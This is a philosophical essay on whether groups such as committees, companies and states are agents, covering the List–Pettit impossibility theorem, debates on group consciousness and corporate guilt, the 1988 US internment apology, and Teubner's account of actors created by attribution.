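The trouble might seem to come from majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it goes further. They considered rules that take each member's judgements on a set of connected propositions and return a set of judgements for the group. They wanted such a rule to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works whatever the members think, provided each member's own judgements are rational.
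- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgements must also be as rational as those of its members. They must be complete, meaning that the group accepts either a proposition or its negation; consistent, meaning that it never accepts both; and deductively closed, meaning that it accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from others it has accepted. List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy all these conditions when a group of two or more people considers two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

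The court example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of judges who accept a statement can matter. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that the defendant did what such a contract forbids, and two accept that these are not both true. Since each statement has the same support, the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has rejected "not both", so by completeness it must accept "both". But "both" implies that there was a contract, which the court has rejected, so its judgements are again inconsistent.

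The same argument covers any larger group with an odd number of members. We can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both points and one who accepts neither, and each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements. Even-numbered groups fail for a simpler reason. If half of the judges think there was a contract and half think there was not, the two statements have equal support, and the court must again accept both or neither. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority, or unanimity, also fails, because the argument does not depend on how many votes are enough.

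Real groups do reach decisions, so they must give up one of these requirements, and List and Pettit describe several ways to do so. Discussion may bring the members' views closer together. For example, majority judgements are consistent if an odd number of members, each with consistent views, can be lined up so that those who accept any given proposition are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. A group can also give up anonymity and let one person or a few directors decide. It can give up systematicity by settling some questions first and deriving the rest, as in the premise-centred procedure. Or it can leave some questions open, though a group that waits for unanimity will leave many pressing ones unanswered.

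These solutions differ in whether they suggest that a group has a mind of its own. If the members can be ordered by their views, the group's judgements are exactly those of the member in the middle, and if a director decides, they are the director's. Weber could describe both cases without mentioning a group agent. The theorem alone therefore shows only that a group cannot treat all its members and all its questions alike and always stay rational, whatever its members think, not that groups have views of their own. The case for a group agent is strongest when the group gives priority to its premises or its past decisions, because it can then reach a set of judgements that no member holds. None of the three workers, for example, accepts all four judgements that the danger is serious, the protection effective, the loss bearable and the rise worth giving up.

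### From a separate judgement to a real agent

Pettit concludes that a group which keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them is an intentional subject, with beliefs and intentions of its own. He requires the group to have rational unity over time, so it must tend to give up beliefs it learns are false and to act when it has a goal and sees how to reach it. Ordinary cooperation requires less. Two people share an intention if they both intend to paint a house together and each knows that the other intends it. But a group could meet that condition and still adopt whatever most members favour each week, without ever being consistent.

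Pettit grants that a group is an odd sort of subject. It cannot see or remember anything except through its members. Its beliefs mostly concern the narrow business for which it exists, and they do not come in degrees, because a motion either passes or fails. The group could not exist without its members, and Pettit calls it distinct from them only in the sense that its judgements can differ from theirs. He says explicitly that one can accept all this and still deny that there is any collective consciousness.

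List's argument that group agents are real is more general. Its first premise is that we cannot explain what certain organised groups do without ascribing agency to them. Its second is that we may provisionally treat as real whatever we have to ascribe to explain something. The second premise applies to groups a principle that many philosophers accept for physics. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because our best explanations need them, and we would reconsider if better explanations did not. List thinks the first premise holds for courts, universities and churches as well as for firms and states. But villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need are not a group agent, even if they share an intention, and neither are workers on strike.

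A group can be an agent even when its members disagree. A firm's directors may disagree bitterly about its future while the firm goes on pursuing profit. List suggests that such a firm fits the economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

The discursive dilemma seems to support List's first premise. Someone who knows only that all three workers oppose giving up their rise will wrongly predict that the company will keep paying it. But she would predict correctly if she also knew how they answered the other questions and which procedure they used. List and Pettit accept this in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, where they say that a group's attitudes "supervene" on its members' contributions, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless those contributions do. Weber could therefore reply that we "have to" treat the group as an agent only because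 we know too little. Several critics have taken up this reply.

### Shorthand, fictions and synchronised individuals

The simplest objection is that talk of a group's beliefs is an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that to say the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. H. D. Lewis gave a moral reason for a similar view shortly after the Second World War. According to Fourie, Lewis thought that respect for the dignity of individuals requires us to recognise that only individuals act and answer for their acts. Neither argument mentions consciousness. Quinton's version can't be right about the three workers, since none of them holds the judgement that the company reaches. Lewis's argument is about who ought to answer for an action, and someone could share his concern and still accept that the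 company reached a judgement.

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, separates three ways of calling a group agent a fiction. The group's agency may be a metaphor, as when people call the bond market nervous. It may really belong to particular people, such as a dictator who speaks for a state. Or it may be a modelling device that our theories could do without. Pettit accepts that some talk of groups is metaphorical but rejects all three views as accounts of properly organised groups. The discursive dilemma shows that majority voting, which Thomas Hobbes thought would let an assembly speak for a group, can produce inconsistent judgements, so the members have to organise themselves so that the group speaks coherently.

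In his view, the group must also be able to stand by what this voice says. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexible purposes, members who go along with the arrangement, the authorising of a voice, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment. *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* treats a group's dealings with others as the practical evidence of agency. According to the paper, the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments, and they are not just fronts for individuals. We can therefore look for commitments as well as examining a voting table. Nobody can hold the bond market to anything, but a supplier can hold a company to an order that its present managers regret.

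Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the impossibility theorem but still thinks that only the members are agents, because they know the rules and can vote strategically. Suppose the three workers vote on the premises, and Dora cares most about keeping her rise. She can vote that the danger is not serious, although she believes it is. Eli votes the same way, so the premise fails by two to one and the workers keep their rise. Eli or Femi could also have saved the rise by changing one vote. If all three vote sincerely and lose the rise, Moen would say this is because they cared more about the company's answers to the premises than about the outcome.

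The person who sets the agenda also has power. A chairperson can ensure that the workers keep their rise by putting only the final question to a vote. Moen cites a result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which he summarises as meaning that any procedure short of dictatorship is open to manipulation when there are three or more possible outcomes. He combines this with Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to explain what it does. So if the members' beliefs and preferences explain the result, we don't need to posit a group mind.

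Moen is right that the members have more control than the voting table suggests. But his explanation requires us to know what each of them cares about most. If we infer this from how they voted, the explanation will fit any result. It also concerns how the decision was made rather than what happens next. Once the minutes record that the company will buy the protection, a manager orders it and an accountant withholds the rise. They act on the recorded decision, and neither needs to know why Dora voted as she did.

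Strategic voting can even leave a group with a false belief that none of its members shares. In another of Moen's examples, three people all know that a premise is true, but two of them vote against it to block a conclusion they dislike. Moen concludes that groups fit the model of an agent poorly, since a group's members are supposed to be its eyes and ears and here they deliberately mislead it. This limits how well we can predict groups by treating them as agents. However, it also gives Pettit another example of a group judgement that no member holds, and people who deal with the group must still take that judgement into account.

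*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) starts from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on the evolution of cooperation. He hypothesizes that from about two million years ago, early humans had to hunt together or starve, and that they learned to form a common goal with a partner in which each had a role that both understood. About 150,000 years ago, when groups had become too large for everyone to know everyone else, people began to rely on conventions that each member of a culture could expect the others to know. Chimpanzees also hunt together, but afterwards each tries to grab the whole catch, so Tomasello infers that each was hunting for itself.

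All these abilities belong to individuals. Spiegel takes Tomasello's talk of a "we" or a plural agent as a convenient abbreviation, and thinks we should understand talk of what Facebook or Russia wants in the same way. She answers the discursive dilemma by saying that if majority voting produces no consistent result, the members have either failed to form a group view or agreed to accept the result of some other rule. She thinks List and Pettit introduce a group mind here unnecessarily.

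She compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics, where physicists can derive simple laws about gases from the statistical behaviour of particles. But when physicists explained heat as the motion of particles, they did not conclude that nothing is hot. Similarly, a complete account of the three workers might explain what the company's judgement consists of without showing that the company had none. Such an account would weaken List's argument more, because he infers that group agents are real from our inability to explain certain things without them. But nobody has yet given one for a large modern firm, and Tomasello's evidence comes mainly from apes and young children. Spiegel argues that we could in principle trace what groups do back to individuals, and she calls for more research on how.

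Neither Moen's argument nor Spiegel's depends on whether companies feel anything. Spiegel says that disputes about the nature of the mental play no role in her paper. She comes closest to relying on consciousness when she rejects a comparison made by List and Pettit. They argue that we can treat a group as an agent without tracing everything to its members, just as we treat a person as an agent without tracing everything to her neurons. Spiegel replies that in a person there are signs that the mental exists in addition to the neurons, but she sees no reason to assume anything similar about groups. She does not say what these signs are, but our own felt experience is an obvious candidate.

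### Acts that begin with people, and beliefs that need a mind

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez developed what Fourie considers the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency. In 1983 he argued that actions can originate only in a corporation's members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions, although he admits that it also shapes them. In the case of the three workers, the order for protective equipment begins with the person who places it. But the intention she carries out is to give up the rise and buy the equipment, which none of the workers wanted. Velasquez could reply that they all intended to abide by the vote, whatever its result. That would trace the action back to people, but it would not identify anyone who had judged that the equipment was worth the money, which is the judgement on which the company acts. His objection is about where actions start,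 so it does not depend on consciousness.

In a later objection, made in 2003, Velasquez distinguished intrinsic from as-if intentionality. Intentionality is the way in which a belief or an intention is about something. He argued that a person's intentionality is intrinsic because her beliefs and purposes literally reside in her conscious mind, whereas a group has intentionality only in an as-if sense. People may ascribe it to a group descriptively, because the group behaves rather like a person with beliefs, or prescriptively, by declaring that everyone is to treat the group as if it had intentions, as legal systems commonly do with companies.

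The distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality comes from the philosopher John Searle, who tied intentionality to consciousness. For Searle, a mental state is about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, because she can bring the belief to mind when she wakes up. A lawn in need of water is "thirsty" only by analogy. Searle accepted that people can intend things together. If people in a park run to a shelter because it starts to rain, each intends to get dry. If dancers make the same movements as part of a ballet, they have a "we-intention", which he thought we cannot break down into separate intentions of the form "I will". But he placed this we-intention in the head of each dancer and did not think that the company needed a mind of its own.

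If Searle is right about intentionality and a corporation has no consciousness, the corporation has no beliefs in the strict sense, however consistent its judgements are. The discursive dilemma doesn't refute this, because it shows only that a group's judgements can differ from its members'. List's definition of an agent doesn't refute it either. The definition doesn't require feeling, but it does require states that represent the world, and Searle would deny that anything could have such states without a capacity for consciousness.

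Pettit replies to the related demand that beliefs be realised in some inherently mental material. He points out that nothing about the biological material of our brains appears inherently mental, so its organisation must be what matters, and a group can have the right organisation. This reply works less well against Searle, who could agree that neurons are ordinary matter and still insist that they produce consciousness while committee meetings do not. To answer him, Pettit must also claim that anything that functions as a believer in every relevant way is a believer, whether or not it could be conscious. Many philosophers accept that claim, but Searle rejected it.

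Pettit's stronger reply to the suggestion that a company's judgements have no definite content is that they get their content from the words members use to express them. If the minutes record that the danger of electrocution is serious, that judgement is about electrocution, and a reader can check whether it is true. Searle himself recognised a similar kind of intentionality, which he called derived and distinguished from the as-if kind. He held that a sentence in French really does mean something, although its meaning derives from the people who use the language.

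Velasquez's contrast between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, as Fourie presents it, leaves no place for derived intentionality. Yet derived intentionality seems to describe a company's recorded judgements better than the comparison with a thirsty lawn does, because the company's view about the danger may well be mistaken, whereas a lawn has no view about water. Searle could grant this and still deny that a company believes what its minutes state, just as a book does not believe its own sentences. But unlike a company, a book does not revise its sentences when new evidence arrives, or order equipment based on them. Whether doing so amounts to belief depends on whether a believer has to be capable of consciousness. Velasquez's argument also requires that a company has no conscious mind, which most people on both sides take for granted.

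## The state: whether collective actors lack consciousness, and whether blame requires it

If companies and states are conscious, they are not examples of agency without consciousness. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that the country may literally have experiences of its own, in addition to those of each American.

Schwitzgebel addresses his argument to materialists, who think people are conscious because of how their matter is organised, not because they have immaterial souls. A bowl of chicken soup contains much the same elements as a brain, so a materialist has to explain what is special about the brain's organisation. Schwitzgebel thinks any explanation broad enough to include the beings materialists already consider conscious will probably include the United States too.

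### Squids, ants and Americans

Schwitzgebel first imagines supersquids, who live on a planet around Sirius. They are as intelligent as we are, and they write about their emotions and dreams. A supersquid's brain is mostly in its thousand tentacles, which exchange light signals. It can detach its tentacles and send them across the sea without interrupting its thoughts. It would be odd to deny that such a creature is conscious merely because water separates the parts of its brain.

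Schwitzgebel imagines the antheads of Antares, which look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects where we have neurons. They take about ten times as long to think as we do, but they join our companies, marry and enjoy Shakespeare. No single insect has any idea who Shakespeare is. If we would accept an anthead as conscious, a conscious being can have other animals as its parts. Schwitzgebel adds that it should make no difference if the insects were as clever as people, provided the anthead's behaviour still arose from their interactions in roughly the same way.

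A being also does not need to be clever to be conscious. Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious, and they would presumably say the same of a rabbit-like animal with detachable limbs. On their view, the United States therefore would not have to be cleverer than a rabbit to be conscious.

Schwitzgebel compares the amounts of information involved. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. There are about 3 × 10⁸ Americans, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If we count one three-hundredth of what reaches these cells as information from other people, we get

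3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

This is a crude estimate, and a large quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, since nobody thinks that a very large download is conscious. But the United States also uses information to pursue goals. Its army goes around mountains, not into them. It watches for dangerous asteroids, counts its population, and tells other countries its position.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from those of individual Americans, and only slightly from the relations between them. If two people sat inside a mammoth and steered it by talking to each other, we would hardly think the mammoth had a mind in addition to theirs. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one part of its brain,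 which then passes on the result. Fred Dretske objected that the country's statements get their content from conscious people, much as a column of mercury is a thermometer only because people use it as one. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of their country, whereas the people who use a thermometer are outside it.

Schwitzgebel's argument has a gap. We accept the aliens as conscious because they talk about their inner lives as we do, and the rabbit because its brain resembles ours. We have neither kind of evidence for the United States. It has no brain, and its official statements do not describe a stream of experience. Schwitzgebel could answer that these are only our grounds for believing that something is conscious, and that a materialist still has to explain what makes it so. That is fair, but it turns the argument into a challenge. He allows for this, since he is not sure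 whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, a challenge to find criteria that exclude it, or a reason to distrust universal theories of the mind.

Kammerer proposed a principle to answer this challenge in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looks ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend on details of its individual members' internal workings.

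### Integrated information

List, who thinks that group agents are real, doubts that they feel anything. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015) he grants that they can have access consciousness. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence. A university even has something like sleep, when its offices close for the vacation and only an emergency, such as a scandal in the press, will wake it. Felt experience is another matter, and here List relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed. According to this theory, a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. In the simplified version that List uses, we measure this as follows:

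1. Describe the system as a set of parts, with a rule that determines each part's next state.
2. Divide the parts into two groups. Leave one group as it is, set the other at random, and measure how uncertain the first group's next state becomes. Then do the same the other way round and add the two results.
3. Find the division for which this sum is smallest in relation to the size of the smaller group. The sum for that division is the system's integration, written Φ (phi).

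Suppose the system is four switches that each flip at every tick of a clock. Its Φ is zero, because setting two of the switches at random makes no difference to the other two. Now suppose the switches form a ring, and each copies the last state of its left-hand neighbour. The weakest division cuts the ring into two pairs of neighbours. If we set one pair at random, one switch in the other pair becomes as unpredictable as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Its partner adds no uncertainty, because it copies a switch whose state we know. The same happens in the other direction, so Φ is two bits.

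Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce consciousness, and its parts seem to be much less integrated. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of a conscious person, they record a complex response that spreads widely. In people who have lost consciousness, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

List argues that a typical group agent has a Φ far below that of a rat or a mouse. The units of a large organisation usually depend on each other much less than the people within each unit do, so it is easy to divide the organisation into weakly connected parts. Most of the information processing also takes place inside individual heads, and communication between people adds only moderately to it. Finally, List thinks that even a board of directors would keep working in a fairly orderly way if a random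 process took the place of some of its members. This last reason is the least convincing. The remaining directors might well stay orderly, but what they did next could still depend heavily on how the random members voted, and Φ measures that dependence.

Nobody has calculated Φ for a human brain or a state. A system of only 300 parts can be divided in two in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe, and we would also have to know exactly how each part affects the others. List therefore has to judge where the weak divisions lie without calculating Φ. Schwitzgebel considers the same country integrated in a massively complex way. List replies that it is integrated in an informal sense, but not in the sense that the theory defines.

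Tononi's theory also includes an exclusion postulate: when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. The brains of a state's citizens presumably have a higher Φ than the state, so the state is not conscious. Without the postulate, List's argument shows only that a state has very little consciousness, because on this theory even a photodiode may have a tiny amount.

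Schwitzgebel rejects the rule. He imagines an election with so many voters and ballot questions that the integration of the whole country rises above that of a single brain. Under the rule, all the voters would then lose consciousness, although each would go on talking and voting as before, and one extra postal vote could cause this. He also asks why someone who grants a photodiode a little experience should find it absurd to grant some to a group. The rule could still be true, but it needs better support than the wish to avoid group minds.

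### What other theories imply

List needs only one claim from integrated information theory, that a system with a low Φ cannot have much consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that does purely mechanical arithmetic and has a very high Φ. If he is right that it would not be conscious, a high Φ is not sufficient for consciousness, though it might still be necessary. But many researchers reject the theory more completely. In 2023, more than a hundred of them signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, a charge others in the field thought unfair. Someone who sees no link between Φ and consciousness has no reason to treat a state's low Φ as evidence about whether it is conscious.

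Other theories give different answers about groups, as List's survey of them shows:

| What consciousness depends on | Could a state be conscious? |
|---|---|
| Having beliefs and goals | Yes, and perhaps a thermostat too |
| Representing one's own mental states | Yes, if it is organised to do so |
| A "global workspace" that gathers information and makes it available throughout the system | Yes, in principle |
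| A living brain like a mammal's | No |
| Neurons that fire in close synchrony | No |
| Integrated information | Barely, or not at all if the exclusion postulate holds |

List objects to all of these except the last. If consciousness required representing one's own mental states, dogs would probably lack it. Neurons also fire in synchrony during seizures, when people lose consciousness. A global workspace might explain access consciousness without explaining why anything is felt. Schwitzgebel's aliens are a problem for the two theories that require a brain like ours.

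Which theory of consciousness is correct therefore matters more here than anything we could find out about the United States. Common opinion agrees with List. He cites experiments by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose participants readily said that a group intended something but were much less willing to say that it felt something. A later study suggests that this reluctance varies between cultures. States are probably not conscious, but we can be less sure of this than we can about a thermostat, so they are not a certain example of agency without consciousness. The explanation of how groups reach judgements of their own is more secure, because it would hold even if groups also felt something.

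### Whether a group can deserve blame

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad. It must be able to understand the options and have access to the evidence it needs to judge them. It must also control which option it takes.

An oil company that decides how often to inspect its pipelines can meet all three conditions. A leak could poison a river, the company can put safety on its board's agenda and ask its engineers for the facts, and it can order more inspections. The company has control even though only the engineers can turn a valve, because it can arrange its work so that somebody will inspect the pipes, whoever is on duty. List and Pettit compare this to water that boils in a closed flask until the glass breaks. One molecule cracks the glass, but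 because the water was boiling, another would have done so if that one had not.

Many philosophers think the conditions are incomplete because they do not include feeling. Gogoshin reports in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that it is almost a foregone conclusion that robots cannot be morally responsible, partly because they lack consciousness or empathy and partly because holding them to account seems senseless. Kenneth Einar Himma, for example, argues that all the conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness, and that praising or censuring something without conscious mental states makes no sense. His argument would exclude an unfeeling company from moral agency as well as an unfeeling robot.

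Guilt might matter for at least two reasons. First, it motivates people. The philosopher Paul Russell compares someone who cannot feel guilt to someone who cannot feel fear. A person without fear may know that a cliff is dangerous, but the knowledge does not affect her as it would affect others. Similarly, a company may know that it has done wrong and respond only to avoid a fine. Second, guilt hurts. People who are angry at a wrongdoer often want her to feel pain over what she did, and an apology made without that pain can seem empty.

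Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, also conclude that robots are not responsible, but for a different reason. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she acquired her values. If somebody had secretly implanted a woman's values in her overnight, she would not be autonomous the next day, however well she reasoned from them. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that being engineered undermines a robot's autonomy in the same way, even if the robot has all the capacities that moral agency usually requires. Giving it feelings would not make it autonomous, since it would still have been engineered. They develop the argument further in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which List cites as a case against the responsibility of collective agents as well as robots.

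An argument from history seems weaker against a state than against a robot. A state's founders choose its first constitution, but the state can later amend it by its own procedures, and an old state may have few of its original commitments left. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, make a similar point about companies. A company has information about its own commitments and can decide to change them, so nobody has bypassed its capacity to reflect.

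### Guilt without the feeling

Björnsson and Hess also answer the objection about guilt. They ask what guilt does in a moral agent, and whether something else could do it in a company. A guilty person believes that she is to blame for something bad, and her attention keeps returning to it. She is disposed to apologise, accept harsh treatment, compensate the victims and change her ways. She does these things at least partly because she was at fault, not just because they are good strategy.

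Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and a first investigation suggests the accusation is true. The board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins to assess the damage. Its employees may privately think the accusation is wrong, and none of them needs to feel guilty. They carry out the policy as they would a plan to sell a new product. In time they may become more careful about the environment without anyone having decided that they should.

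Acme can even do this for the right reason. It may have adopted its policy of compensating victims to protect its reputation. But if the policy now requires Acme to compensate people it has harmed, finding that it has harmed someone is enough to start the process, and nobody has to work out whether paying will be profitable. Björnsson and Hess point out that people, too, may have learned or evolved to feel guilty because it was useful, and can still apologise simply because they were wrong.

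They reply to the demand for pain by denying that guilt must hurt for someone to be a fit target of blame. They also suggest that a company trying to change its values will come into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments, and that this conflict is disruptive and unwelcome to it, as pain is to a person. The first reply is better, because inconsistency in a company's procedures is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants a wrongdoer to suffer.

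Björnsson and Hess conclude only that if a company's commitments can play the role of beliefs and desires, then other states of the company can play the role of guilt. A reader who finds corporate guilt absurd may instead conclude that companies were never agents. *Zombies Incorporated* comes close to this, arguing that companies only mimic real agents because they lack conscious experience. But it still finds practical reasons to hold them responsible, partly because doing so may help them behave better. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether companies deserve blame, rather than whether to blame them.

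### An apology from the United States

In August 1988, President Reagan signed an act in which Congress apologised on behalf of the nation for the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. From 1942, the government had forced about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, to leave their homes and live in camps. Congress attributed this to racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership. It promised $20,000 to each survivor and set up a fund to inform the public about the internment.

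If only someone who can feel guilty can really apologise, it is hard to say who apologised in 1988 for the internment of Japanese Americans. President Roosevelt, who had authorised it, had been dead for over forty years. Some members of Congress may have felt ashamed of their country, but few could have felt guilty of something others did when they themselves were young or not yet born. Norman Mineta, a congressman who worked to get the act passed, had been sent to a camp as a boy. On this view, Congress recorded that a wrong had been done and the government paid compensation, but the survivors did not receive an apology from a wrongdoer who was sorry.

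List and Pettit's conditions give a different result. In 1942 the United States faced a choice of obvious moral significance. It had intelligence reports that most Japanese Americans were loyal, and it could have left them in their homes. It was still the same state in 1988, just as it was still bound by its old treaties and debts, so it could answer for what it had done. Mineta's innocence did not matter, because he was helping to express the state's judgement about itself, not confessing.

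This would make the apology appropriate, but not yet sincere. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company is sincere in expressing values if those values guide what it says or does. By that standard, the payments are some evidence that the United States was sincere, since they cost it a good deal of money. A harder test would be how it treats an unpopular minority in a later war. If it disregarded the act as soon as it faced a new threat, we would have reason to call the apology insincere, whatever Reagan or the members of Congress felt when they approved it.

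Learning that the United States is conscious after all would not help much. Schwitzgebel says that defenders of its consciousness can refuse to guess what, if anything, it feels like for a country to enforce an embargo. They could also refuse to guess what it feels like for a country to pay compensation. A conscious United States might have apologised without feeling anything like remorse, so the survivors would still have had to judge it by what it did.

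The view that blame requires feeling is right about apologies between friends. When a friend apologises, we care whether she is sorry, and we would be hurt to learn that she had only followed a good policy. But survivors who ask a state to admit a wrong, pay for it and not repeat it are asking for things a state can do. Björnsson and Hess's account explains why these demands make sense, and why a state can say the right words and still fail to meet them.

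### Being responsible and being owed concern

Whether someone can be blamed and whether they can be wronged are separate questions. A newborn baby is responsible for nothing, but it would be wrong to hurt her. List and Pettit think a company is in the opposite position. They would hold it responsible for an oil spill, but give it only rights that serve the interests of people, and perhaps of individual animals. It should be able to make contracts, for instance, because that benefits people.

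Critics asked how List and Pettit could justify giving a woman rights of her own but a company only borrowed ones, when both are agents by the same definition. List answers that the difference may lie in consciousness. Perhaps only things capable of felt experience matter morally for their own sake. He applies this to *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not restrict certain corporate spending on political campaigns. On List's view, the companies, unlike citizens, had no claim of their own to free speech, and the question should have been whether letting companies spend the money is good for people.

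*Zombies Incorporated* uses the same difference to argue in the other direction. It argues that we owe an important kind of moral concern to any agent with a psychology like ours, and that we don't owe it to companies, so companies are not such agents. Björnsson and Hess avoid this conclusion by denying that we must owe moral concern to every moral agent. Their view seems to fit the oil company more naturally, because the reasons for blaming it for a spill don't imply that it can be hurt.

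List gives consciousness a larger role here than in his account of responsibility, so his uncertainty about group consciousness matters more. When Czechoslovakia split into two countries at the end of 1992, people asked what this would mean for Czechs and Slovaks, and on List's view there was nobody else to consider. If Schwitzgebel is right about large states, Czechoslovakia itself may also have needed consideration, though he says he does not know whether conscious groups would have rights.

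## Animals on trial and software that makes contracts: actors created by attribution

In 1522 a church court in Autun, in eastern France, tried the rats of the diocese for eating and wantonly destroying the barley crop. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner retells the case in *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007). The bishop's vicar summoned the rats and appointed a local lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them. Chassenée cited Aristotle, Virgil, Gregory the Great and the law in Exodus about oxen that gore people, but he won on procedure. The court could not settle how much time to give the rats to appear, so it adjourned indefinitely, and the rats won by default.

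Teubner counts over two hundred well-recorded animal trials in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. The defendants included pigs, eels, weevils and termites. A dog in Austria spent a year in prison, and pigs awaiting execution for murder lived in the same prisons as human criminals.

Philosophers who ask whether a company or a state is an actor usually look for properties, such as consistent judgements or something that works like guilt. The rats of Autun had some properties of this kind, since they wanted barley, could find it, and may well have felt hunger and fear. But the court treated them as if they could understand a summons and obey or ignore it, and they could not. People can therefore attribute acts to something that, even if conscious, cannot take part in their communication.

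Teubner favours the view that an entity becomes an actor because others attribute acts to it, not because of its own properties. In his view, the number of non-human actors has varied with the way societies were organised, not with the progress of science. He adds that the law has also denied some human beings, such as slaves and women, the standing of actors. Legislators later let married women make contracts without any new discovery about women's ability to understand them.

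### An actor made of messages

Teubner adopts Luhmann's idea that attribution creates actors, which Luhmann applied to organisations. For Luhmann, a collective actor is a series of messages, not a group of people. The series becomes an actor when it meets two conditions. Some of its messages must describe the series itself, and people must attribute messages, as actions, to whatever this description names.

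Suppose four neighbours exchange emails about a neglected footpath. Then one of them starts to sign as "Friends of the Mill Path", another records the Friends' decision about the bridge, and they agree on who may write in the Friends' name. The council addresses its reply to the Friends rather than to the neighbour who typed the letter. A local newspaper reports that the Friends have rejected the council's offer. The Friends are now a collective actor. Even if all four neighbours moved away and others took their places, the council could still hold the Friends to what they had agreed.

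List and Pettit would test whether the Friends' judgements are consistent and guide their actions, while Luhmann's test is whether later messages treat earlier ones as the Friends' own. A political party that makes contradictory promises may fail List and Pettit's test but pass Luhmann's, because voters and journalists still treat the promises as the party's and blame it for breaking them.

On Teubner's reading, organisations become actors largely through processes outside them. International politics turns territories and peoples into states, because a people needs an organisation that can speak for it in order to take part. Markets similarly turn bundles of contracts between individuals into firms. This gives Luhmann an answer to Weber's claim that only individuals act. If a company consists of messages, its denial can't be shorthand for the acts of its members, though Weber would reject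 the premise.

The rats of Autun do not meet the requirement of a self-description, because they did not communicate about themselves as a group. Luhmann restricted action to human beings and social systems, and thought artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning. Teubner thinks Luhmann restricted action too narrowly.

### From uncertain causes to an uncertain partner

Economists say we treat companies as persons because it saves money when many parties have to make contracts with each other. Lawyers point out that a church or company can outlive its members. Teubner adds that treating something as a person helps people act when they can't find out how it works. It does so through three presumptions, which he also calls fictions.

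Suppose a coffee wholesaler's largest customer is a supermarket that orders through a program. She has no access to the code, and last month the orders fell.

- Black box: she gives up trying to find out what happens inside the program and experiments instead. She raises her price by two per cent and watches what the program orders.
- Double contingency, in which each side chooses in view of the other's choice: she stops treating the orders as effects of her price and treats them as decisions. The program could have bought elsewhere, she supposes, and its next order depends on what she offers.
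- Addressability: she deals with the program as if it could understand and reply. She reads a smaller order as an objection to her price and answers it with a discount.

The wholesaler has learned nothing more about the code, but she can now work on what to offer next instead of asking what causes the orders to fall, a question she can't answer. Her remaining uncertainty is the kind people always have about those they bargain with.

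Teubner notes that this resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that Dennett's stance is for predicting what a system will do, while personification guides the wholesaler's own action. It can guide her even if the program is not rational and she predicts its behavior badly.

The presumptions may be false, but Teubner denies that the resulting "persons" are mere fairy tales. He uses the Latin word *persona*, which means a mask. The wholesaler can address only the mask, but real processes behind it affect what happens to her. If the supermarket changes the program, offers that used to work will fail, and she will have to learn again how to deal with it.

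He goes further and argues that people and adaptable software can form a genuine social system. In his view, it is enough that the people can interpret the program's output as an utterance that carries information, and that the exchange continues. He compares this to prayer, in which the believer's side of the communication makes up for uncertainty about the other side. But the comparison shows only that people can keep up their own side of an exchange. It leaves open whether anything else takes part, since a congregation can pray together for centuries whether or not anyone hears.

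### Latour's actants

The French sociologist Bruno Latour admitted many more actors than Luhmann did. His list of what political ecology deals with includes regulations, equipment, consumers, habits, calves, cows and pigs. He called such things "actants". Something can be an actant without understanding anything, as long as it changes what other actors do, in a way that a series of trials can show, and resists what people currently know about it.

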